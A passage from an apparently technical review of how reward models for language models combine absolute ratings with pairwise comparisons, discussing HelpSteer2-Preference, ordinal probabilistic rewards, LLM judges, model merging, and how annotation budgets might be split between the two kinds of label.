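| Gemma 2B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 comparisons and HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |

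These are large gains, but the starting point was low. The smaller model's rating output was barely better than chance when trained alone. One reason may be the averaging. HelpSteer2's attributes include verbosity, so a plain mean gives wordier answers higher scores. Wang and colleagues instead searched for a separate weight for each attribute, from −1 to 1.

The joint network was also trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of extra comparisons, which are what RewardBench tests. With Gemma and the larger dataset, a model trained only on comparisons scored 68.2%, while the joint network's rating output scored 63.6%. Much of the gain may therefore come from adding data better suited to the benchmark.

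The comparison output improved too, from 68.2% to 72.8% with the larger dataset and from 64.2% to 71.0% with the smaller one. This improvement is more persuasive because the benchmark does not test ratings. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept only the rated answers that also appeared in the comparison data, so the ratings added labels but no new text. They then optimised a small language model against the reward model and judged the results with a larger reward model. The joint network's comparison output did about as well as the average of both outputs. In best-of-N sampling, averaging two separately trained models worked worse than using the comparison model alone, so the benefit seems to have come from sharing the network.

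The paper's theory is weaker than its experiments. According to one theorem, the average predicted rating is at least $c\,r - \varepsilon$, where $r$ is the comparison score. The paper doesn't show that $\varepsilon$ is small, and when it is large the bound permits almost any rating. By another theorem, joint training lowers the error of both outputs when there is enough data. This theorem assumes that a single set of network weights is right for both kinds of label, which is doubtful when people judge differently in the two formats.

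### Ratings first, then comparisons

In the best-known experiment on combining the labels, HelpSteer2-Preference (2024), Wang and colleagues trained on one type of label and then the other. They started every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used ratings and comparisons of the same answers. They tested the models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers in four categories, and averaged the four categories' accuracies.

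| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
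| Helpfulness, then plain comparisons | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness, then comparisons with margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

When trained on only one kind of label, the best rating model scored 93.0% and the best comparison model 92.7%, so the choice between them made little difference. Starting from the helpfulness model raised the score for every comparison loss by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Only the weighted loss produced a model that scored higher than the helpfulness model itself.

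The last row comes from a trick with the network's parameters. If $\theta_1$ are the parameters after rating training and $\theta_2$ those after comparison training as well, the final model continues past $\theta_2$ in the same direction:

$$\theta = \theta_1 + f\,(\theta_2 - \theta_1), \qquad f = 1.52.$$

A factor of 1 would give back the 93.7% model. The extrapolated model had the highest score on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

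The order of the stages matters. Training on comparisons first and helpfulness ratings second gave 92.2%, below ratings alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the scores. A comparison model's scores ran from about −35 to 5, so an answer with a score of −15 and a rating of 3 starts the second stage with a squared error of 324. Training on ratings first avoids this problem because the comparison loss depends only on the differences between scores.

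Comparison training also removes the rating scale the model learned in the first stage. The helpfulness model's predictions mostly fell between 0 and 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful". The final model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.50 to 2.65, and an answer scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Wang and colleagues recommend the rating model for filtering data with an absolute cut-off and the two-stage model for RLHF. Training on ratings and then on comparisons therefore produces a model that ranks answers well but whose scores have no clear absolute meaning, unless the second stage also includes some ratings.

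### How much 0.7 points shows

Training on both labels instead of ratings alone raised the score by 0.7 points, or about 21 of the 2,985 pairs if all pairs counted equally. If the two models ranked 4% of the pairs differently, about 120, a net lead of 21 pairs would have a standard error of 11 and be a little under two standard errors from zero.

That calculation doesn't account for the use of RewardBench to select the models. For each method, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, tested up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench, and reported the best result. All the methods had this advantage, but the two-stage model had it twice because its starting model had been selected the same way. For the extrapolated model, they also tried nearly 30 values of $f$. A rise of 0.4 points after that many attempts is weak evidence that extrapolation helps.

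After publication, a maintainer of RewardBench pointed out that 42 training prompts shared wording with test prompts. Retraining without those prompts, which made up less than half a percent of the data, lowered the score from 93.7% to 93.3%. Either the overlap had inflated the score, and part of the gain wasn't real, or a very small change to the data can move the score by more than half of the gain.

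The benchmark is also biased, because GPT-4 supplied the correct answers for some of the Chat-Hard pairs. A rival model, whose training data probably included GPT-4's judgements, beat the extrapolated model by 11 to 19 points on those pairs, but by at most 2.2 points on the pairs that people had labelled. A 0.7-point difference in the overall score is small compared with the gap on the GPT-4-labelled pairs.

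Still, there is some evidence that the comparisons added information. As a control, Wang and colleagues replaced the real comparisons in the second stage with ones derived from the ratings. The score was 92.9%, no better than before the second stage, so extra training on the old labels doesn't explain the rise. The difference between real and derived comparisons was larger outside RewardBench. A language model trained by DPO on the real comparisons scored 40.4% on AlpacaEval, against 32.6% for one trained on the derived comparisons, and the standard errors were below 2 points. That result shows the value of collecting comparisons directly, but it doesn't measure the value of adding ratings to them.

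Wang and colleagues trained a language model against their final two-stage reward model, and the language model's score on Arena Hard, a test of hard prompts, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. They didn't repeat the run with the 93.0% ratings-only model, which would have been the most useful test, so nobody knows how much of the rise depended on using both labels.

### A probability for every score

The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, from *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), combines both kinds of label in one loss and keeps the rating scale. The method prompts a language model to score an answer from 1 to 9, where 1–3 is bad, 4–6 normal and 7–9 good. It takes the probability the model gives to each digit, rather than a generated score, and rescales the nine probabilities to add up to 1. The answer's reward is the mean of this distribution, and the model needs no new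 output layer.

The chance that A beats B is the chance that A gets the higher score in two independent draws:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_A(i) \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} p_B(j).$$

Suppose the model gives A a 50% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of an 8, and gives B a 30% chance of a 2, 30% of a 5 and 40% of a 7. If A scores 6, it beats B's 2 and 5, which contributes $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. If A scores 8, it always wins, which contributes 0.5. The probability that A beats B is therefore 0.8, and if A won the comparison, the loss is $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$.

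If A is also labeled good and B normal, the strictest method counts only combinations in which A scores 7 to 9 and B scores 4 to 6. Here the only such combination is A's 8 with B's 5, which has a probability of $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ and a loss of 1.90. A drawback is that every score from 7 to 9 satisfies A's label equally, so the loss doesn't reward a wider gap once both scores are in their regions.

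The paper relaxes the limits with a method it calls region flooding. For a good answer that beats a normal one, the method counts every combination in which both scores lie between 4 and 9 and A's is higher. The 6 with the 5, the 8 with the 5 and the 8 with the 7 now count, giving $0.15 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.5$ and a loss of 0.69. This is higher than the unlabelled loss because the model gave B a 30% chance of a 2, which is too low for a normal answer.

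The limits keep a normal answer's score from falling too low, but the comparison still pulls it towards one end of its range. The loss is lowest at 4 for a normal answer that loses to a good one, and at 6 for one that beats a bad one. So the model learns roughly three levels, and where each answer falls within its level depends on how the answers are ordered.

### Better levels, mixed rankings

The researchers trained models of four sizes on 130,000 comparisons, with and without the quality labels. GPT-4o supplied most of these labels. The table gives accuracy without the labels and then with them. PPE Preference contains human votes, PPE Correctness tests for correct answers to questions with checkable solutions, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

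| Model size | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 87.8 → 86.2 | 61.1 → 62.3 | 61.3 → 62.4 | 71.5 → 70.1 |
| 14B | 89.3 → 87.3 | 63.0 → 63.4 | 64.3 → 65.6 | 73.8 → 72.8 |
| 32B | 91.3 → 88.9 | 63.9 → 64.6 | 66.1 → 67.3 | 75.6 → 74.8 |
| 72B | 89.3 → 89.1 | 65.1 → 65.3 | 64.3 → 66.4 | 73.5 → 74.2 |

The labels improved scores on both PPE tests at every model size, but lowered them on RewardBench at every size and on RMB at all but the largest. The average score across the four benchmarks fell slightly for three of the four models.

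The paper's explanation is noise in the labels. For mathematics and code, the researchers checked answers against known solutions and marked wrong ones as bad, but for other topics they had to rely on GPT-4o. That would explain the gains on PPE Correctness, but not the results on RewardBench. The losses there were in the reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. Accuracy in that category fell by between 5.7 and 11.6 points, while accuracy on difficult chat pairs rose at every size. If the labels were most reliable on checkable tasks, the pattern should have been the opposite.

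A control on the 32B model gave a similar result. A model that learned to predict the three quality levels, and scored answers by the average predicted level, averaged 70.6% over the four benchmarks. The model trained on comparisons alone averaged 74.2%, and the one trained on both averaged 73.9%. So adding the quality labels to the comparisons did not, on average, improve the ranking of answers to the same prompt.

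Training on quality labels made the absolute scores considerably more accurate. The researchers sorted the 32B models' scores on RewardBench answers into bad, normal and good, and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. Accuracy was 81.0% without quality labels in training and 90.9% with them. Expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. On the same benchmark, the quality labels lowered pair accuracy by 2.4 points, so a developer who looked only at pairs would have rejected the better-calibrated model. However, GPT-4o also helped make the training labels, so part of the improvement may be agreement with GPT-4o's judgments.

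Six expert annotators sorted the role-play answers into the three levels, and a label counted only if at least two agreed. These quality labels improved every measure on the role-play data. With role-play data alone, they raised the average of four measures from 64.3% to 65.4%. The gain was about twice as large when general comparisons were mixed in. In that mixed setting, accuracy on pairs rose from 74.4% to 75.8%, and the share of prompts whose top-scoring answer was not bad rose from 56.1% to 59.3%.

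The top-scoring answer was still bad for about 41% of prompts. About 69% of the answers in the test were bad, so some prompts may have had no good answer to choose. A model that predicts absolute quality could at least flag those prompts, but the four measures only compare answers to the same prompt, so they don't test this. The difference between these results and the general ones suggests that careful human labels are more useful than cheap AI labels, although the topics also differ.

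### Reward models that write out a judgement

A language model can also act as a reward model by writing its reasoning and then a verdict. It can give a single answer a score or a yes-or-no verdict, or pick the better of two answers. Because the model produces only text, one network can learn both tasks with no change to its outputs. *mR3* (2025), for example, trains one model on both single-answer scores and pairwise choices with the same loss, the negative log-probability of each word in a reference judgement.

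*mR3* sums its loss over the words of each judgement, so long judgements count for more than short ones. If judgements comparing two answers are longer than those rating one, pairwise comparisons get unintended extra weight.

Training on one task doesn't reliably teach the other. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained models to judge single images, then tested them on choosing the safer of two. A model trained to imitate reference judgements was right 49.4% of the time, down from 73.1% before training, while one trained by reinforcement learning reached 82.2%. The imitation-trained model seems to have learned the single-image format along with the judgement. However, *J4R* (2025) cites earlier work in which training on single answers improved pairwise choices.

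A judge can output absolute ratings even if it was trained only on comparisons. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a pairwise judge and a single-answer judge from the same 22,000 synthetic comparisons. The pairwise judge received a reward for naming the better answer, and a further reward if it was right with the answers shown in both orders. The single-answer judge scored each answer from 0 to 10 without seeing the other, and received a reward if the better answer got the higher score. Because scores of 9 and 8 received the same reward as scores of 3 and 2, its training contained no more information about the absolute level of quality than any other set of comparisons.

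*MENLO* (2025) does the reverse. It found that judges evaluated answers better in pairs than one at a time, so it trained judges to predict five-point grades from pairs of answers. The labels are absolute, and the second answer serves as context. Because these judges are trained on pairs, they are awkward to use for checking a single answer.

### Joint training or merged models

Prometheus 2, a 2024 model that writes judgements, averages the parameters of two copies of a network, one trained on single-answer scores and the other on pairwise choices. This worked better than training one network on both kinds of label. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) found the opposite and offer an explanation in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*.

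Take a single parameter, and suppose that both losses are roughly quadratic. Let the single-answer loss be lowest at $\theta_1$ with curvature $h_1$, and the pairwise loss at $\theta_2$ with curvature $h_2$. Merging with weight $w$ gives the plain average $w\theta_1 + (1-w)\theta_2$. Joint training, with a share $w$ of single-answer examples, gives

$$\theta_{\text{joint}} = \frac{w\,h_1\theta_1 + (1-w)\,h_2\theta_2}{w\,h_1 + (1-w)\,h_2}.$$

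The two results are the same when the curvatures are equal. If the pairwise loss is flat, $h_2$ is 0 and joint training stays at $\theta_1$, but merging still moves towards $\theta_2$, even though the pairwise data did not determine that value.

In an ordinary reward model, the average score of a prompt's answers is one of these flat directions, because shifting all the scores equally doesn't change the comparison loss. Suppose a model trained only on ratings scores A and B at 3.5 and 2.5, while one trained only on comparisons scores them at −4 and −6. If scores are linear in the parameters, averaging the two models' parameters gives scores of −0.25 and −1.75. The gap of 1.5 is a sensible compromise, but the average score of −1 is halfway between the 3 learned from ratings and an arbitrary −5. Joint training would give a gap between 1 and 2 and leave the average at 3.

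Merging has its own advantage when the two models learned from unrelated data, because their errors are partly independent and averaging cancels some of them. Zangooei and colleagues argue that this is why merging worked for Prometheus 2, whose two datasets came from different sources.

They built their own pairs from the single-answer data, in which each answer is labelled as meeting or failing a criterion such as factual correctness. For each answer, a language model wrote a second answer to the same prompt that was as similar as possible but meant to get the opposite label. A different model then compared the two in both orders, and they kept only the pairs it judged as intended for the training set. Each pair has one answer on each side of the cut-off, so it is more informative about the level than an ordinary comparison between two good answers.

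They trained an 8-billion-parameter model separately for each of six criteria and tested it on single answers. The table gives the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here weights the "yes" and "no" classes equally.

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Merged, at the best weight tested | 86.6 |
| Joint | 90.4 |

The model learned almost nothing about judging single answers from pairs alone, but adding pairs to the single-answer data raised the score by 2.5 points. Joint training scored highest on all six criteria. Its gains over training on single answers alone ranged from about 1 point on leaks of unsafe content to 4.7 points on made-up facts. Merging beat single-answer training on only two criteria.

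The comparison isn't quite fair to single-answer training, because every pair contains a newly written answer with a known label that the single-answer model wasn't trained on. Adding those answers as single examples might have produced some of the same gain, but the main experiment didn't test this. The reported spread also comes from testing the same trained model ten times, so it doesn't include variation between training runs.

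The experiment also did not measure the curvatures or repeat the test with pairs from an unrelated source, where the theory predicts that merging should catch up. FairJudge, a 2026 model that Zangooei and colleagues describe, ties the tasks together differently. It judges the same answers in both formats and is trained to make the two verdicts agree. This is sensible if both formats measure one quality, but if people weigh things differently when they see two answers side by side, the training removes a difference that exists in the labels.

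## Choosing between ratings and comparisons on a fixed budget

A developer starting without labels has to decide how many ratings and comparisons to buy. They can compare the two by how much useful information each provides per minute of annotator time, which depends on how noisy the labels are, how long they take, and what the scores are for. Filtering with a single cut-off requires every answer's score to be at the right absolute level, whereas only the differences between scores matter for ranking. A developer who only needs to find the best five answers out of a hundred would waste money on precise scores for the worst eighty.

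### How much one label reveals

Suppose A beats B with probability $p$ under the Bradley–Terry model. If A wins, the slope of the log-probability with respect to the gap is $1-p$, and if B wins, it is $-p$. The average squared slope is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p).$$

A comparison's Fisher information about the score gap between two answers is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first answer is preferred. With $m$ comparisons of the same pair, the variance of the estimated gap is roughly $1/\big(m\,p(1-p)\big)$, so 16 comparisons of two equally good answers give a standard error of 0.5.

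The table shows how quickly this information falls as the gap grows. The last column gives the information in a five-point rating, using the thresholds from the earlier example (−2.5, −1, 1 and 2.5). In that column, the gap is the distance between the item and the middle of the scale.

| Distance | Stronger item wins | Information in a comparison | Comparisons needed to match one between equals | Information in a five-point rating |
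|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 38 | 0.07 |

Comparing a very good answer with a very bad one gives little information because the result is predictable. A five-point rating is about equally informative across the range its thresholds cover, and becomes less informative only when most ratings are 5s or 1s. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down has a single threshold, so it becomes less informative as an answer's quality gets further from that threshold, exactly as a comparison does when the gap in quality between the two answers grows.

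If both items are near the middle of the scale, rating each one once gives an information of 0.15 about the gap between them. A single comparison therefore gives more information than the two ratings only when the gap is below about 1.5.

The number of linked items matters too. If people spread $m$ labels evenly over $n$ items of similar quality, the variance of the estimated gap between any two items is

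$$\frac{n-1}{0.25\,m} \ \text{ for comparisons}, \qquad \frac{2n}{0.30\,m} \ \text{ for ratings}.$$

With two items, it takes 3.3 times as many ratings to do as well as comparisons. With a large set in which every pair is compared, it takes only 1.7 times as many. Reward datasets often have two answers per prompt, which is the best case for comparisons if only the gap between the answers' scores matters, but the worst case if the absolute level of the scores matters.

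### When comparing beats scoring

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derived a condition for choosing between the two labels. They assume that a rating is the item's quality plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and that comparisons follow Thurstone's Case V with noise $\sigma_c$ on the difference. With $m$ labels spread evenly over $n$ items, the expected squared error per item in the worst case is

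$$\sigma_r^2\,\frac{n}{m} \ \text{ for ratings}, \qquad \text{between } b_1\sigma_c^2\,\frac{n}{m} \text{ and } b_2\sigma_c^2\,\frac{n}{m} \ \text{ for comparisons}.$$

The factors $b_1$ and $b_2$ depend only on how widely the qualities may spread relative to the noise. Comparisons are better if $b_2\sigma_c^2 < \sigma_r^2$, and ratings are better if $b_1\sigma_c^2 > \sigma_r^2$. The numbers of labels and items cancel, so a small pilot could settle the choice for a large project. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, recommends such a pilot, measuring the noise of both kinds of label on a few items with known answers.

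The condition is too loose to use as it stands, though. With the factors printed in the 2014 version, and qualities within one unit of comparison noise of zero, comparisons are certain to be better only if ratings are 100 times as noisy, and ratings are certain to be better only if they have less than half a percent of the noise of comparisons. The two kinds of noise were of similar size in the four tasks that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reanalysed.

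For each of seven tasks, Shah and colleagues recruited 100 online workers and randomly assigned each one either to give every item a number or to compare the same items in pairs. They turned the numbers into comparisons by subtracting consecutive answers from the same person, counting a tie as half an error. The tagline and search-result tasks have no right answers, so "error" for them means how often people disagreed. The time per judgement is the median time for a task divided by its number of judgements.

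| Task | Items | Error, comparisons | Error, subtracted ratings | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 25 | 6% | 17% | 8 | 7 |
| Ages in photographs | 10 | 13% | 17% | 6 | 7 |
| Distances between cities | 16 | 17% | 20% | 11 | 9 |
| Spelling mistakes | 8 | 40% | 42% | 79 | 66 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 10 | 20% | 29% | 13 | 13 |
| Advertising taglines | 10 | 44% | 42% | 50 | 34 |
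| Relevance of search results | 20 | 31% | 35% | 11 | 9 |

Direct comparisons had a lower error than subtracted ratings in six of the seven tasks. Rater offsets can't explain this, since both ratings in each subtraction came from the same person. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each in their heads. But with about 50 people per group, only the differences for circles and piano notes are clearly larger than sampling error. In the 2014 version of the paper, the error for subtracted distance ratings was 46%, which would have made that difference by far the largest, but in the later version it is 20%.

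*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six of the tasks together and found that comparisons people made directly follow a different distribution from those computed by subtracting ratings (p = 0.003). Extra noise in the ratings would be enough to produce this difference, so the result doesn't show that people valued different things in the two formats.

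Shah and colleagues also report that comparing was much faster, but they timed whole tasks, and the comparison group made half as many judgements as the rating group. Per judgement, a comparison took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as a rating. Time spent on instructions would inflate the comparison figure slightly more, because it is spread over fewer judgements. Comparing two items is still quicker than rating both.

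Lower error per judgement doesn't guarantee better final scores. To test this, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five people from each group and fitted a Thurstone model to the comparisons or a normal model to the ratings. Kendall's tau measures how well the estimated order matches the true one, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, ratings |
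|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons produced the better order in all three tasks, with half as many judgements. For spelling mistakes, the squared errors were practically equal, so the choice depends on whether the developer wants an order or scores. The evaluation centred and rescaled the true values first, so it gave no credit for getting the level right. The result for distances also depends on the analysis, since Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found ratings more accurate than comparisons on the same task.

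A budget for comparisons also has to be divided between pairs. If people use 90 comparisons to compare all 45 pairs of ten similar-quality items twice, the estimated gap between any two items has a variance of 0.4. If they instead compare each item ten times with the next one in a chain, the variance is still 0.4 for neighbours but 3.6 for the two ends, because the errors of nine links add up. In an experiment with 140 workers, Shah and colleagues found the lowest error when people compared all pairs and the highest with a chain. They conjectured a general formula for how the error depends on which pairs are compared, and Lee and Courtade later confirmed one direction of it in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

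### When a mixture wins in SCoRa's simulations

Fageot and colleagues used their SCoRa model, which treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, to test mixtures of ratings and comparisons. They assigned true scores to 100 simulated items, set a budget and a price for each label, and spent part of the budget on comparisons and the rest on ratings.

In the plain version, scores were normally distributed, a rating cost the same as a comparison, and people judged randomly chosen items. Spending everything on ratings, everything on comparisons, or half on each gave nearly the same correlation with the true scores at every budget, with comparisons alone very slightly ahead.

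Fageot and colleagues then looked for a setting where it would, and changed several things at once:

- A few items had far higher scores than the rest, because the scores came from a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.
- The measure of accuracy gave each item a weight of $e^{\text{true score}}$, so errors on the top items counted most.
- A comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating.
- The ratings came first, and a pair's chance of being compared was then proportional to $e^{\hat q_A + \hat q_B}$, where $\hat q$ is the quality estimated from the ratings.

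Here, mixing ratings and comparisons beat using either alone. The gain was largest with like-or-dislike ratings, a price ratio of eight, and items grouped into five known clusters. At the highest budget in that version, the weighted correlation was about 0.6 for either type of label alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. Spending anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget on comparisons worked about equally well.

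That budget would allow 1,000 ratings of every item, but most answers in a reward dataset get only a handful. The smallest budget in these experiments, five ratings per item, is closer to practice. The mixture still did best there, but with continuous ratings, which carry much more information than a like.

Part of the gain comes from choosing pairs well, which a developer can do without ratings. The comparisons-only runs had no first round to guide that choice. Fageot and colleagues checked this in one setting by using comparisons for the first round as well. Starting with ratings still gave the best result, with about half the budget going to each type of label. They didn't vary the other changes one at a time, so it is unclear which of them a mixture needs to give the best result.

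The accuracy measure is also odd. With 100 Cauchy scores, the best item typically leads the second by more than 20 points, so its weight would be hundreds of millions of times larger than the second's. The printed formula would return almost exactly 1 for any method that gave the best item a positive score. The reported values are well below 1, so the code presumably rescales the scores first, and it is unknown how much the top items counted.

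### Finding the best few

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (October 2026) drops the fixed split and chooses each label in the light of all the earlier ones. The goal is to pick the $k$ best of many items. The loss is the total quality of the true best $k$ minus the total quality of the $k$ items picked, so confusing two nearly equal items costs little. Ratings are thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the model keeps a normal distribution over the qualities of all items. The allocation rule repeats these steps:

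1. Set a cut-off so that the expected number of items above it is $k$.
2. For each item now among the best $k$, compute how far below the cut-off it is expected to fall, counting zero if it lies above. For every other item, do the reverse. The sum is the expected loss from misplaced items.
3. For every possible rating and comparison, predict how much it would reduce the uncertainty about each item, keeping the current best estimates fixed.
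4. Recompute the expected loss with the reduced uncertainty, and divide the improvement by the label's price.
5. Collect the label with the best ratio, update the distribution and start again.

Suppose one item is estimated to be 0.5 below the cut-off and another 3 below, both with a standard deviation of 1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.8 lowers the expected loss by 0.068 for the first item, from 0.198 to 0.130, but by less than 0.0004 for the second. Under this rule, labels therefore go to items near the cut-off whose estimates are uncertain.

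Step 3 also counts indirect effects. If A has beaten B and B then beats C, the estimate for A rises too, even though nobody judged A again.

Near the end of the budget, the method switches to the knowledge gradient, a short-sighted rule that picks the label with the largest immediate expected improvement in the final selection. Used from the start, this rule often gets stuck. One thumbs-up can move an estimate only by a limited amount, so sometimes no single label could change the selection, and the rule then values every label at zero.

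### The trap of learning the average

The first version of the rule unfairly favoured ratings because it counted information that couldn't help the selection. A rating carries some information about the average quality of all the items, and learning the average reduces the uncertainty about each of them. Comparisons carry no information about the average. But the average doesn't affect which items are best. If all 40 candidates turn out to be two points better than expected, the best two are still the same two.

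The final version uses a cut-off that moves with the items:

$$a(q) = a_0 + \sum_i b_i\,(q_i - \hat q_i), \qquad \sum_i b_i = 1.$$

Here $\hat q_i$ is the current estimate for item $i$, and the weights $b_i$ are largest for items near the cut-off. If every quality rises by 2, the cut-off also rises by 2 and each item stays the same distance from it, so learning the average quality has no value here.

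This correction ignores each prompt's average, so it suits a reward model used for best-of-N sampling but not one used to filter across prompts. Filtering depends on those averages, so a developer who wants to filter should use a method that takes them into account.

### Thumbs first, comparisons later

The simulations used 10 to 160 items and a budget equal to four ratings per item, with each comparison using two or three times as much of the budget as a rating. A rating of a random item was correct 75% of the time, and a comparison of two random items 85% of the time. In the first half of the budget, the rule selected mostly ratings, spread almost evenly at first and then increasingly concentrated on the better items. In the second half, it shifted gradually to comparisons near the boundary.

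| Alternative | Final loss relative to the full method |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 1.3 to 16 times as high |
| Comparisons only, at a price of 2 | About the same |
| Ratings for the first half of the budget, then comparisons | Higher in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29% |
| Knowledge gradient, with the new rule when stuck | Higher in 23 of 24 settings, by up to 281% |
| RateRank, an earlier method for mixing the two labels | 1.7 to 12 times as high |

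Ratings helped most when comparisons were expensive. As the cost of a comparison rose from two ratings to three, the loss rose by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the full method.

By the paper's formulas, when nothing is known about any item, a rating removes about 32% of the variance of one item's quality, and a comparison removes about 25% for each of two items. It is therefore better to start with ratings only if a comparison costs more than roughly 1.6 times as much as a rating. A comparison cost 0.9 to 1.5 times as much as a rating in the tasks of Shah and colleagues, and less than half as much for the images in TID2013. At such prices, comparisons alone might well do best at finding the top few items, unless people have to read two long texts for each comparison.

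The method performed fairly well under most wrong assumptions. Its loss increased most when annotators were much more accurate than it assumed, rising 41% with 80 items and 74% with 160 compared with the same method under correct assumptions. Differences in rater strictness had little effect, but every label in that test came from a different person, so those differences averaged out.

Choosing labels one at a time is also impractical with a large team of annotators. Sending the work out in 32 batches instead raised the loss by 5% to 8%, a small increase that the convenience justifies. With only four batches, the loss rose by 31% to 145%.

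### From choosing items to training a reward model

Both sets of simulations score the items that people judged, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has seen. What counts is then how much a label reveals about the network's parameters. If the score is a weighted sum of features, $r = x^\top\beta$, the information about the weights is

$$p(1-p)\,(x_A - x_B)(x_A - x_B)^\top \ \text{ for a comparison}, \qquad I_r\, x x^\top \ \text{ for a rating},$$

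where $I_r$ is the information in the rating from the first table. A comparison reveals nothing about features that the two answers share, including anything that depends only on the prompt. Two copies of an answer that differ by one comma are perfectly matched, with $p = 0.5$, and still teach the model almost nothing. The best pairs for training have similar scores but different features, such as a short correct answer and a longer one with a small mistake.

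Seeking out close pairs has a drawback that the simulations don't include. When two answers are nearly equal, annotators choose between them out of small habits or by tie-breaking rules, such as the preference for shorter answers in HelpSteer2-Preference.

The simulations also count each label separately against the budget, but the same annotator can rate and compare answers in one sitting. As Fageot and colleagues point out, reading takes most of the effort when texts are long. Suppose each answer takes 60 seconds to read and each judgement takes 5. A comparison then takes 125 seconds, and rating both answers as well brings the total to 135 seconds, or 8% more.

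The extra ratings are worth about that much for estimating the gap alone. With an error correlation of 0.8, as in the earlier example, two labels from one person are worth about 1.1 independent ones, so the developer gains roughly as much as from 8% more comparisons. The ratings also provide the level, so for long answers, collecting both labels is a good default whenever the developer can use the level. For short answers that take a few seconds to read, the extra clicks are a large part of the cost, and the developer may do better to collect ratings on only a sample of prompts.

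These are calculations, not experimental results. Neither simulation trains a neural network or includes raters who are consistently strict or lenient, whose strictness changes over time, or who weigh accuracy and style differently when rating than when comparing. Wang and colleagues' experiments on HelpSteer2 come closer to testing this directly, but they compared the two kinds of label on the same answers, not at the same cost. A direct test would split the same number of annotator hours between ratings and comparisons in several ways, train a reward model on each set of labels, and measure how well each model ranks answers to new prompts and how accurate a single cut-off is across those prompts.
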